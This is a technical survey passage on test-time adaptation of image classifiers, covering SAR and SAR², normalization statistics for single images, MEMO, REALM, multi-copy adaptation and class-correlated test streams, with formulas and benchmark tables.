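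SAR uses EATA's entropy threshold as a rough substitute for a limit on the gradient norm. Entropy has a fixed range for a given number of classes, so an entropy threshold carries over between models more easily than a gradient-norm threshold. The entropy threshold removes many images with large gradients, but also uncertain images with small gradients. It can't remove confident images with large gradients, so SAR tries to make the model less sensitive to them.

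### The sharpness-aware step

A minimum of the loss is sharp if small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply, and flat if they hardly raise it. A large misleading update should therefore do less damage near a flat minimum. SAR looks for one by minimizing the highest entropy within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}E(\theta+\epsilon).$$

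Foret and colleagues introduced this approach, called sharpness-aware minimization, for supervised training in 2021. Finding the worst perturbation $\epsilon$ exactly would be slow, so the method uses a linear approximation:

$$E(\theta+\epsilon)\approx E(\theta)+\epsilon^\top g,\qquad g=\nabla E(\theta).$$

Only the second term depends on $\epsilon$. It can't exceed $\lVert\epsilon\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert$, and it reaches this value when $\epsilon$ points in the same direction as $g$. The worst perturbation of length $\rho$ is therefore

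$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The exact derivative of $E(\theta+\hat\epsilon)$ would also account for how $\hat\epsilon$ changes with $\theta$, which requires second derivatives. SAR leaves this part out. It computes the gradient at the perturbed parameters and applies it to the original ones:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla E(\theta+\hat\epsilon).$$

For example, take the loss $L(a,b)=\tfrac12ab^2$ with $a>0$. Every point with $b=0$ is a minimum, and $a$ determines how sharp it is. Moving $b$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.5 if $a=4$, but by only 0.125 if $a=1$. Starting from $a=4$ and $b=0.1$, with $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.04$, one step goes as follows:

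1. The gradient is $(\tfrac12b^2,\,ab)=(0.005,\,0.4)$, and its length is about 0.4.
2. The perturbation is about $(0.006,\,0.5)$, which leads to the point $(4.006,\,0.6)$.
3. The gradient at that point is about $(0.18,\,2.40)$.
4. Applying it to the original parameters gives $a\approx3.993$ and $b\approx0.004$.

Ordinary gradient descent would have given $a=3.9998$ and $b=0.084$. Both steps lower the loss, but the sharpness-aware step reduces $a$ 36 times as much, so it moves faster toward the flatter minima.

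SAR uses $\rho=0.05$ throughout. On the class-by-class stream with shot noise, the transformer's accuracy was between 47.2% and 47.7% for $\rho$ from 0.03 to 0.1, but 40.3% for $\rho=0.01$. The second gradient adds little time because SAR computes both gradients only for images that pass the filter. On severe Gaussian noise, 12,710 of 50,000 images passed, and SAR took 115 seconds, five more than Tent.

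SAR also differs from Tent by adapting the scale and shift parameters only in the earlier layers. It keeps the last of ResNet-50's four stages and the last three blocks of the transformer fixed because deeper layers are more sensitive.

Finally, SAR resets the model if it seems to have collapsed. It keeps a moving average of the entropy of accepted images, giving each new value a weight of 0.1, and restores the source parameters if the average drops below 0.2. If the average is 1.5 when the model collapses and every new entropy is close to zero, the reset comes after about 20 updates. However, an accurate model could also average below 0.2 on easy images with ten classes, so the threshold chosen for ImageNet may not suit other tasks.

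### What each part of SAR contributes

Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to entropy minimization. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with plain Tent for comparison:

| Network and stream | Tent | Entropy baseline | With filter | With flatness | With reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GN ResNet, class by class | 22.0 | 24.6 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| GN ResNet, single images | 21.5 | 24.7 | 32.8 | 34.4 | 34.2 |
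| GN ResNet, mixed corruptions | 13.4 | 33.5 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Transformer, class by class | 47.3 | 47.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| Transformer, single images | 47.7 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Transformer, mixed corruptions | 16.5 | 18.5 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |

The filter makes the largest difference in four of the six rows. The ResNet on mixed corruptions is an exception, because the entropy baseline there already scores 20 points more than Tent, probably because it shares SAR's fixed last layers. If so, keeping those layers fixed accounts for most of SAR's improvement in that row, while the filter adds 4.6 points and the flatness term 0.1.

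The flatness term helps mostly by preventing a few failures. On the class-by-class stream, it raised the ResNet's accuracy on fog from 2.4% to 49.3%, which accounts for about three fifths of its average gain. On Gaussian noise, accuracy changed only from 34.5% to 33.8%. Loss plots show a wider low-entropy region around SAR's parameters than around Tent's. The plots don't show how much of this width comes from the filter, and the table has no results for the flatness term without the filter.

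The reset helps even less often. On the transformer's class-by-class stream, its whole gain in accuracy came from two corruptions, snow (from 19.7% to 49.1%) and frost (from 22.1% to 48.3%). Adding the reset to Tent raised the ResNet's average accuracy on this stream from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the 30.6% it reached without adaptation.

The complete SAR method beat EATA in five of the six settings, by 0.2 to 9.7 points, and lost by 2.0 points in the sixth, the ResNet on single images. SAR's advantage over Tent depends on severity. On the transformer's class-by-class stream, it was 10.7 points at severity 5 and 1.8 at severity 3, where Tent rarely failed. SAR can still lower accuracy, as it did on the ResNet's class-by-class stream, where accuracy on elastic distortion fell from 18.7% to 7.1%.

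### Regularizing the features: SAR²

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, looked for earlier signs of collapse in the features that enter the final layer. They measured two properties. Redundancy is the extent to which different features carry the same information:

$$R=\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i\ne j}r_{ij}^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ across a set of examples. With only two features, $R$ is 0.02 for a correlation of 0.1 and 1.62 for a correlation of 0.9.

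Inequity measures bias toward particular classes. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector and $h$ the final layer, then

$$I=\ln C-H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(h(\mu))\bigr).$$

An average over many classes should not resemble any one of them, so the classifier's prediction for it should not favor any class. Inequity is zero if the prediction for $\mu$ is uniform and $\ln C$ if the prediction puts all probability on one class.

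Both measures were higher under more severe corruption, even before adaptation. When Tent later collapsed, inequity had been growing at an increasing rate from early on, while redundancy stayed level or fell at first and then rose sharply. In most of the eight cases examined, the model collapsed onto the class that the average feature vector had favored at the start. For fog this was class 974, geyser in the usual numbering, the same class that absorbed Nielen and colleagues' foggy images.

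To test whether the initial state of the features matters, Niu and colleagues took a few steps to reduce feature redundancy and inequity before starting Tent on the group-normalized ResNet. With Gaussian noise arriving class by class, Tent's accuracy was 2.6% without these steps, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. These results give stronger evidence than the recordings did that collapse depends on the model's condition before the first entropy step.

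SAR² adds both measures to SAR's loss as penalties:

$$S(x)\,E^{SA}+\alpha R^{SA}+\beta I^{SA}.$$

Here $S(x)$ is 1 for images that pass the entropy filter and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights, and $SA$ marks terms whose gradients SAR² computes at perturbed parameters.

SAR² computes the penalties on class centroids, the average features of the images predicted as each class, instead of directly on the current images. Correlations can't be computed from a single image, and in a batch from one class, reducing redundancy could push apart images that belong together. SAR² stores one centroid per class in a bank. For classes in the current batch, it uses centroids computed from that batch and blends them into the bank. It uses the stored centroids for absent classes. The updates begin once 100 classes have a centroid.

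Older methods discourage collapse by maximizing marginal entropy. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, a uniform average prediction gives each class a total probability of only 0.064 across all the images, so the model has to become less confident about individual images. The inequity penalty averages the features before classifying them, so each prediction can stay confident. When Niu and colleagues added the two penalties to Tent on ordinary shuffled streams, marginal entropy raised the ResNet's accuracy from 25.1% to 38.2%, and inequity raised it to 48.9%.

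The next table compares SAR² with SAR and ReCAP. In the last row, the model meets all 15 corruptions in turn, each sorted by class, without a scheduled reset:

| Stream, severity 5 | ResNet: SAR | ReCAP | SAR² | Transformer: SAR | ReCAP | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class by class | 37.2 | 45.8 | 51.7 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| Single images | 34.5 | 46.4 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| Mixed corruptions | 38.3 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
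| Continuous, class by class | 27.4 | 21.3 | 49.3 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

SAR² took 226 seconds to process 50,000 images, about twice as long as SAR. Applying the penalties only to selected images cut this to 163 seconds but lowered accuracy on mixed corruptions by 0.4 points.

On the transformer, SAR's accuracy averaged 57.1% over the first three streams. Adding only the inequity penalty raised this to 61.1%, adding only the redundancy penalty raised it to 62.8%, and adding both raised it to 64.4%. But SAR² also uses learning rates four to five times as high as SAR's, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference. A test that changed only $\alpha$, the weight of the redundancy penalty, suggests that they account for most of it. On Gaussian noise with the ResNet, raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 1,000 increased accuracy from 34.2% to 41.7%, compared with 33.1% for SAR.

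The redundancy penalty works even without entropy minimization. On ordinary shuffled streams, the penalty alone raised the group-normalized ResNet from 30.6% to 49.1%, and Tent's loss added only 1.6 points more. On the transformer, the penalty alone reached 52.5%, Tent alone 47.9%, and the two together 60.9%. Entropy minimization contributes much more on the transformer than on the ResNet.

### Later tests by other groups

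Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced SAR's accuracy in *The Batch Size Can Be One*. They measured 35.9% with the group-normalized ResNet on single images, close to the original 34.5%. SAR's accuracy was the same when the images arrived class by class, whereas EATA's fell from 38.2% to 30.8%.

Newer methods are more accurate. On the shuffled stream of single images, Hwang and colleagues measured accuracies of 42.9% for DeYO, 46.9% for ReCAP and 49.6% for their own method, which moves features toward fixed target points for each class. SAR's results varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, compared with 1.95 for DeYO and 1.52 for ReCAP. In a hundred runs on fog, some recent methods collapsed up to two thirds of the time, so an average over a few runs can be misleading.

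SAR has no special advantage under milder conditions. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) used batches of 64, and SAR ranked between fifth and seventh on the three test sets. SAR averaged 65.4% accuracy, which rose to 67.6% with ten passes over the data.

*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) provides evidence that the filter matters. SAR and EATA were equally stable on a sequence of corruptions without resets, while Tent's error tended to rise. The paper attributes this stability to rejecting unreliable images, which both methods do, even though EATA has no flatness term.

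SAR and its three conditions remain standard in comparisons, for example in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*. *MixTTA* (2026) corrects features by mixing information between channels. Adding this correction to existing methods raised accuracy on mixed corruptions by 0.8 points for SAR, 1.1 for ReCAP, 2.4 for EATA and 2.9 for DeYO, but did not help Tent.

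## Very small batches and single images

Adapting to one or a few images has two problems. Batch-normalization layers estimate means and variances from few examples, so the estimates are noisy. A model can also lower the entropy of a single prediction just by raising the probability of the top-ranked class, without learning anything about the image. Group and layer normalization avoid only the noisy statistics, and Tent still lowered the accuracy of Niu and colleagues' group-normalized ResNet-50 when images arrived one at a time.

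### How far off the statistics are

When a layer blends source and batch statistics, the pseudo-sample size $N$ sets how many images the source statistics count as. Schneider and colleagues worked out how far the blend should lie from the true target statistics, for one channel whose $n$ test activations are independent draws from a normal distribution. Their measure is the squared Wasserstein distance, here without the division by the source variance. If $w=n/(n+N)$ is again the weight of the test batch, the expected distance is at least

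$$L=\left(\sigma_t-\sqrt{(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)\sigma_t^2}\,\right)^2+(1-w)^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+\frac{w^2\sigma_t^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the error in the standard deviation. The second is the part of the shift that remains because the blend still includes the source mean. The third is the noise in the test batch's mean.

Suppose the source mean is 0, the target mean is 1 and both variances are 1:

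| Test examples | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | Source statistics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=1$ | 2.0 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| $n=32$ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

With one example and no source statistics, adaptation doubles the distance. A single value has no spread around its own mean, so the estimated variance is zero and the first term is 1. Noise in the mean adds another 1. With 32 examples, this noise almost disappears, and the source statistics contribute more error than the noise does.

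The best $N$ depends mainly on the size of the shift. Without the first term, $L$ is smallest at $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, whatever the batch size. This gives $N=1$ for a shift of one standard deviation and $N=16$ for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

In the example, $N=1$ is better than $N=16$ for a single test value. But when Schneider and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on single images, $N=16$ lowered the mCE, while $N=1$ raised it far above its level without adaptation. Smaller shifts could explain part of this difference. If the target mean is 0.5 instead of 1, $N=16$ is better, with an $L$ of 0.23 compared with 0.40 for $N=1$.

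The formula also leaves out the structure of the network. Convolutional layers average over positions as well as images, so a single image gives ResNet-50 12,544 values per channel near the input and 49 in the last stage. These values carry some information about the corruption, which is why adapting to one image can help at all. But they aren't independent, because they all come from the same picture. A foggy photograph that is mostly sky gives the mean for sky rather than for foggy photographs in general. Schneider and colleagues use the bound only as a qualitative guide, and recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

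If a layer uses no source statistics, the number of images needed to beat the unadapted model depends on how much adaptation can help. On ImageNet-C, about 8 images were enough to beat the unadapted ResNet-50. It took more than 32 images on ImageNet-R and more than 64 on ObjectNet, and the gains on both were smaller.

### Statistics from a stream or from copies

One way to get better estimates is to accumulate them over a stream. Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, proposed Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA), which starts from the source statistics and moves them a little with each image. If $\mu_k$ is the mean for image $k$, the running mean becomes

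$$\hat\mu_k=(1-m_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+m_k\,\mu_k,\qquad m_k=0.1\times0.94^k+0.005,$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The momentum $m_k$ is the weight of the newest image. It starts near 0.1 and decays toward a floor of 0.005, so early images move the statistics quickly and later ones refine them.

With a constant momentum, the estimate is either unstable or slow to adapt. At a momentum of 0.1, the last ten images always make up 65% of the estimate, so it keeps fluctuating. At 0.005, the source statistics still have 61% of the weight after a hundred images. Mirza and colleagues observed both problems when they held the momentum fixed.

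DUA computes each image's statistics from a batch of 64 randomly flipped, cropped and rotated copies. Eight copies work nearly as well. The table follows a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The weights follow from the formula, and the errors are averages over 300 random orderings of the images:

| Images seen | Weight of newest image | Weight left to source statistics | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
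| 0 | none | 100% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 63% | 36.4% |
| 25 | 2.6% | 25% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 12% | 27.2% |

The order of the images hardly mattered. The standard deviation between orderings was at most 0.4 points.

In the main comparison, DUA had an error of 26.8% after seeing less than 1% of the test images, while statistics recomputed on the whole test set gave 32.9%. DUA's use of augmented copies and the weight it still gives the source statistics may explain why it did better with much less data. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-18, recomputed statistics did slightly better, with an error of 77.3% compared with 78.2% for DUA and 86.2% without adaptation.

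Mirza and colleagues also adapted an object detector to simulated fog. Its average precision for cars rose from 30.9% to 51.4%, still well below the 71.3% of a detector trained on labeled foggy images. When the adapted detector was given clear images again, it did at most slightly worse on them than before adaptation and soon recovered, probably because DUA never changes the weights.

DUA carries its statistics from one image to the next, so consecutive images need to share a disturbance. SITA (single image test-time adaptation) avoids this requirement by starting again for each image. It computes statistics from augmented copies of the image and blends them with the source statistics. The copies make the estimate steadier, but they all show the same content, so 64 copies of one photograph aren't equivalent to 64 different photographs. MixNorm combines the two approaches by mixing a running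 average over the stream with statistics from the current image and an augmented copy of it.

TTN, short for test-time normalization, mixes source and batch statistics using a separate weight for each channel. The bound supports using separate weights, since the best $N$ is small for a channel whose mean shifts a lot and large for one whose mean barely shifts. TTN learns the weights from labeled source images and augmented versions of them, after ordinary training but before deployment, and then keeps them fixed. It is the only one of the four methods that needs source data, since DUA, SITA and MixNorm use only the means and variances already stored in the model.

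### Marginal entropy over augmented views

Better statistics do not give the model a useful objective for a single image. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, obtain one from the principle that a small distortion shouldn't change the label. They make $B$ augmented views of the image, average the predictions $p_1,\dots,p_B$ to get $\bar p$, and minimize the marginal entropy $H(\bar p)$. This quantity splits exactly into two parts:

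$$H(\bar p)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

Marginal entropy is the sum of the average entropy of the individual predictions and a measure of their disagreement. Suppose one view gives two classes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and another view gives 0.02 and 0.98. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.10, but their average gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the marginal entropy is 0.69. The model can lower it only by making the predictions for the two views agree.

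Encouraging agreement across augmented views can also change the predicted class. For example, a model might give an image a probability of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", but give "dog" 0.8 on each of three augmented views. Minimizing the entropy of the original prediction would raise the probability of "cat". The average probability of "dog" over all four views is 0.71, so minimizing the entropy of the averaged prediction (the marginal entropy) pushes every view toward "dog", including the original.

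For each test image, MEMO does the following:

1. It creates the views with AugMix, whose distortions differ from those in the corruption benchmarks.
2. It averages the predictions and computes the marginal entropy.
3. It takes one gradient step on all the weights of the network.
4. It classifies the original image with the updated network, then restores the source weights.

In networks with batch normalization, MEMO also blends in the statistics of the single image with $N=16$. The table therefore lists those statistics separately, along with the result of averaging the predictions over the views without any adaptation. The transformer is a small model designed for robustness. The ImageNet-C columns give mCE and the others top-1 error, all in percent:

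| Method | ResNet-50: ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Transformer: ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Averaged predictions | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Single-image statistics | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Tent, batches of 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

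Of the 6.8 points that ResNet-50 gained on ImageNet-C, 5.3 came from the normalization statistics and only 1.5 from the gradient step. The transformer gained much more from the gradient step, and MEMO beat Tent on the transformer despite using only one image at a time. A batch of images with the same corruption helped ResNet-50 far more than 64 views of one image.

MEMO has an advantage on ImageNet-A because it doesn't rely on many images sharing a disturbance, and the images in that dataset don't share one. The largest gain was on a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on billions of Instagram images, where MEMO lowered the error from 54.9% to 43.2%. Averaging the predictions instead gave an error of 49.1%.

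Encouraging agreement between views helped less than one would expect from MEMO's design. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the disagreement term and minimized only the average entropy of the views, the transformer's mCE was 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for MEMO. On ImageNet-A, the simpler loss did slightly better than MEMO, at 69.7%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making the model confident on several distorted versions of the image at once.

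MEMO is slow. With 64 views, it took 0.97 seconds per image on ResNet-50, or about 13.5 hours for 50,000 images. Recomputing statistics from a single image took 0.025 seconds. Most of MEMO's running time went to creating the views one after another, so creating them in parallel could make it faster. With four views, MEMO took 0.10 seconds per image and still improved accuracy noticeably.

MEMO also learns nothing from the stream, because it restores the weights after each image. When Zhang and colleagues left out the reset, the model tended to predict the same label for every image with full confidence. *REALM*, by Seto, Theobald and colleagues, reports the same failure with both MEMO and Tent in a group-normalized ResNet-26 on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Minimizing marginal entropy can't prevent this, because a model that gives every image the same label also gives every view the same label.

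### A softer penalty for uncertain images

A model that keeps its updates between images can learn from many single images, but each update depends on one prediction that may be wrong. EATA's entropy filter discards the most uncertain images, which Seto and colleagues found wasteful at a batch size of one. On ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, EATA updated the model on only about 10,000 of 50,000 images. On CIFAR-10-C, it used fewer than two thirds of the images, and only about half of the first 2,000, when the model most needed to adapt.

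In their analysis, EATA's filter amounts to capping the entropy at a threshold. Above the cap the loss is flat, so its gradient is zero. Their method, REALM (robust entropy adaptive loss minimization), replaces the cap with a curve that keeps rising but flattens gradually:

$$\rho(H)=\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\,C\left[\left(\frac{H/\lambda}{2-\alpha}+1\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right].$$

Here $C$ is a scaling constant, not the number of classes, $\lambda$ sets the entropy at which the curve begins to flatten, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 2, sets how strongly it flattens. Differentiating shows how much weight an image's entropy gradient keeps, relative to a prediction with zero entropy:

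$$w(H)=\left(1+\frac{H}{(2-\alpha)\lambda}\right)^{\alpha/2-1}.$$

With the initial ImageNet settings, $\alpha=0.15$ and $\lambda=0.4\ln1000\approx2.76$, an image's weight is 0.85 at an entropy of 1, 0.65 at 3 and 0.49 at 6. EATA would ignore the images with entropies of 3 and 6. REALM updates $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ along with the model during adaptation, and keeps EATA's test for redundant images.

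Seto and colleagues compared the methods on single images at the highest severity, using group-normalized networks. The table gives average accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.3 | 30.6 |
| MEMO, with resets | 70.3 | 31.2 |
| SAR | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| EATA | 73.3 | 36.5 |
| REALM | 77.5 | 37.8 |

MEMO gained only 0.6 points on the ResNet-50 that has no batch statistics to correct. This fits the earlier result that most of MEMO's gain on an ordinary ResNet-50 came from correcting batch statistics.

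REALM's advantage depends on the architecture. On Gaussian noise, it led with a ConvNeXt, at 54.8% accuracy to SAR's 51.4%, but trailed SAR with a vision transformer, at 36.4% to 41.0%. REALM also learned slowly from single images. When Seto and colleagues adapted the ResNet-50 on some of the noisy images and tested it on 10,000 others, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 18.1% after 1,024 images and to 25.2% after 20,000. The soft penalty is therefore a modest improvement over a filter, and later methods such as SAR² do much better under the same conditions.

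### The same entropy with different accuracy

Even when adaptation on single images succeeds, the final entropy may say little about the result. In July 2026, *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* reported five runs of DeYO on images with severe zoom blur, one image at a time. The settings were identical except for the random seed:

| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy (%) | Distance from source parameters |
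|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5 | 0.93 |

Selecting the lowest-entropy model from this group would have meant choosing the one with 34.6% accuracy over the one with 45.1%. Selecting the highest-entropy model would have given even lower accuracy. The final parameters were on average 0.51 apart, more than half their distance from the source model, so the runs had reached different solutions. The paper calls this underspecification, meaning that the objective doesn't determine which of several low-entropy models is the right one.

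Zoom blur is an extreme case, though. In the same paper, DeYO on a vision transformer had a standard deviation between seeds of 4.8 points on zoom blur, but at most 0.3 on 11 of the 15 corruptions. On a group-normalized ResNet-50, the unstable corruptions were zoom blur and fog. Entropy minimization usually led to similar accuracy across seeds, but the entropy did not indicate when accuracy would vary.

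The proposed remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalization parameters at once and average their predictions. The copies start from the source model and use different optimizer settings, while the other weights stay fixed and shared. With $K$ copies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, the loss is

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell(X;\theta_i)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K),$$

where $\ell$ is the entropy loss on the input $X$ and $\Omega$ is a term that keeps the copies from converging on the same solution. One version of $\Omega$ rewards Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copies' predictions. Another is meant to make their losses respond to different changes in the input, by penalizing similar input gradients. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward similarity instead, presumably a misprint.) A third approach, Stein variational gradient descent, replaces the ordinary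 update with one that moves the copies toward low entropy and pushes them apart in parameter space.

The table gives the vision transformer's accuracy on single images at the highest severity, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Zoom blur | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| DeYO, one model | 38.4 | 60.6 |
| Plain average of several copies | 47.2 | 62.2 |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 51.3 | 62.9 |
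| Different input gradients | 50.7 | 63.1 |
| Different predictions | 54.8 | 63.4 |

Plain averaging accounts for more than half of the best method's gain over DeYO, and the terms that keep the copies apart add at most 1.2 points. The improvement is largest where single runs differ most. On the group-normalized ResNet-50, the version with different input gradients raised average accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9%. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 58.9%. Using several copies requires more computation, since each makes its own predictions and needs its own gradient.

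Averaging reduces the risk of relying on one unlucky run, but it doesn't identify which copies are accurate. Without labels, low final entropy is not enough reason to prefer one adapted model over another or to conclude that adaptation worked.

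## Unequal class frequencies and correlated test streams

Most of the experiments so far used shuffled test sets in which every class is equally common. Real data depart from this in three ways, which papers often merge under the name "label shift":

- **Fixed change in class frequencies:** The target data have different proportions from the source data, but these stay the same over time. For example, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, trained a model on ultrasound images of which 84% came from patients with fatty livers, then tested it on images from another institution, where the share was 69%.
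- **Long-tailed target:** A few classes are common and many are rare, so a typical batch contains no example of most classes.
- **Correlated stream:** Neighboring inputs tend to share a class, as in video, where an object stays in view for many frames. The classes may still be equally common over the whole stream, as in the class-by-class tests of SAR.

Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, varied class frequencies and order separately. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes, including results for their own method, DELTA:

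| Stream | CIFAR-100-C: new statistics | Tent | Tent with DELTA | ImageNet-C: new statistics | Tent | Tent with DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, balanced | 64.6 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 31.5 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| Shuffled, long-tailed | 64.3 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 31.5 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| Correlated, balanced | 49.0 | 49.7 | 68.5 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 43.1 |
| Correlated, long-tailed | 49.8 | 50.3 | 67.7 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 42.1 |

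Correlation reduced accuracy far more than the long tail did. On CIFAR-100-C, it pushed both standard methods below the unadapted model's 53.5% accuracy. But the long tail in this test was mild. The most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest and made up about 2.5% of the images, compared with 1% if all 100 classes were equally common. A shuffled batch of 200 images therefore still covers most classes.

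### How batch statistics erase class information

Suppose a channel outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. In a balanced batch, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization changes nothing. In a batch that is 90% cats, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The value for a cat then becomes $(1-0.8)/0.6\approx0.33$, which is a third of the usual evidence for "cat", and the value for a dog becomes $(-1-0.8)/0.6=-3$, which is three times the usual evidence for "dog".

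In a batch of only cats, the mean is 1 and every cat's value becomes 0, so the signal disappears. Small differences between the cats make the problem worse. If three cats have values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the layer divides by a standard deviation of only 0.08 and returns about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so the first cat's value now resembles a dog's.

Vianna and colleagues observed this effect on CIFAR-10. When they computed the statistics from images of a single class, the model did very poorly on that class. They also found that some channels are much more sensitive to class than others, and that later layers are more sensitive than early ones.

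One remedy recomputes the statistics of only some channels. Before deployment, the method runs labeled training images through the network one class at a time and measures how much each channel's statistics change. During testing, the channels that changed most keep their source statistics. The share of channels kept this way rises steadily from none in the first normalization layer to all in the last. The method needs labeled source data but no tuning.

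Class frequencies may also explain some failures on real data. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, transferred models between three collections of photographs. Recomputing the normalization statistics lowered ResNet-50's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally, by 0.119 on average and helped in none of six transfers. It lowered EfficientNet-B0's score by 0.060 and raised MobileNetV2's by 0.013. The loss tended to be larger where class frequencies differed more (a rank correlation of 0.62 over 18 results). But all 18 results come from the same three collections, which also differ in background and lighting, so the correlation is weak evidence that class frequencies caused the loss.

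### Normalizing with more than the current batch

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) replaces batch normalization with a layer that corrects the source statistics separately for each image. If a channel has $L$ positions and source mean and standard deviation $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$, its mean over one image should differ by chance from $\mu_s$ by about $\sigma_s/\sqrt L$. The layer ignores deviations of up to four times this amount and corrects only for the excess.

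With $L=64$, $\mu_s=0$ and $\sigma_s=1$, the margin is $4/8=0.5$. The layer keeps the source mean of 0 for an image with a mean of 0.4, and subtracts 1.5 for an image with a mean of 2. A cat's reading of 1 becomes 0.5 after the subtraction and a dog's reading becomes −0.5, regardless of which images surround them. The variance follows a similar rule. NOTE doesn't work with an ordinary trained model because the network has to be trained with these layers.

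To adapt the layers, NOTE collects a more balanced batch in a memory of 64 images. For each new image, it does the following:

1. It predicts a class and, if the memory has room, stores the image.
2. If the memory is full and the predicted class is not the most common one there, the new image replaces a random image from the most common class.
3. If the predicted class is already the most common, the new image replaces one from its own class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of images of that class in memory and $n$ is the number seen so far.
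4. After every 64 images, NOTE uses the memory to update the stored statistics slightly and to take one entropy step on the scale and shift parameters.

Suppose a car's camera records 500 cars and then 20 pedestrians. The memory first fills with 64 cars, and each pedestrian replaces one of them, which leaves 44 cars and 20 pedestrians. The next car has about a 9% chance of entering the memory.

The table gives classification errors. The last three rows use naturally ordered data: driving scenes with simulated rain, human activities recorded by accelerometers, and behavior recorded by phone sensors.

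| Test data | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent | NOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | 42.3 | 21.6 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, correlated | 42.3 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 21.1 |
| Driving scenes | 12.3 | 35.4 | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| Accelerometers | 62.6 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 51.0 |
| Phone sensors | 50.2 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 45.4 |

Most of the gain on correlated CIFAR-10-C came from the new layer, which lowered the error to 24.6% without any memory. When Gong and colleagues added a memory filled with a random sample of past images, the error fell to 20.5%. Balancing the memory by class gave no further improvement, which makes sense because classes were balanced over the whole stream, so a random sample was already close to balanced.

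NOTE can fail on longer streams. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, tested it on correlated streams that passed through all 15 corruptions without a reset. On CIFAR-100-C, its error rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last.

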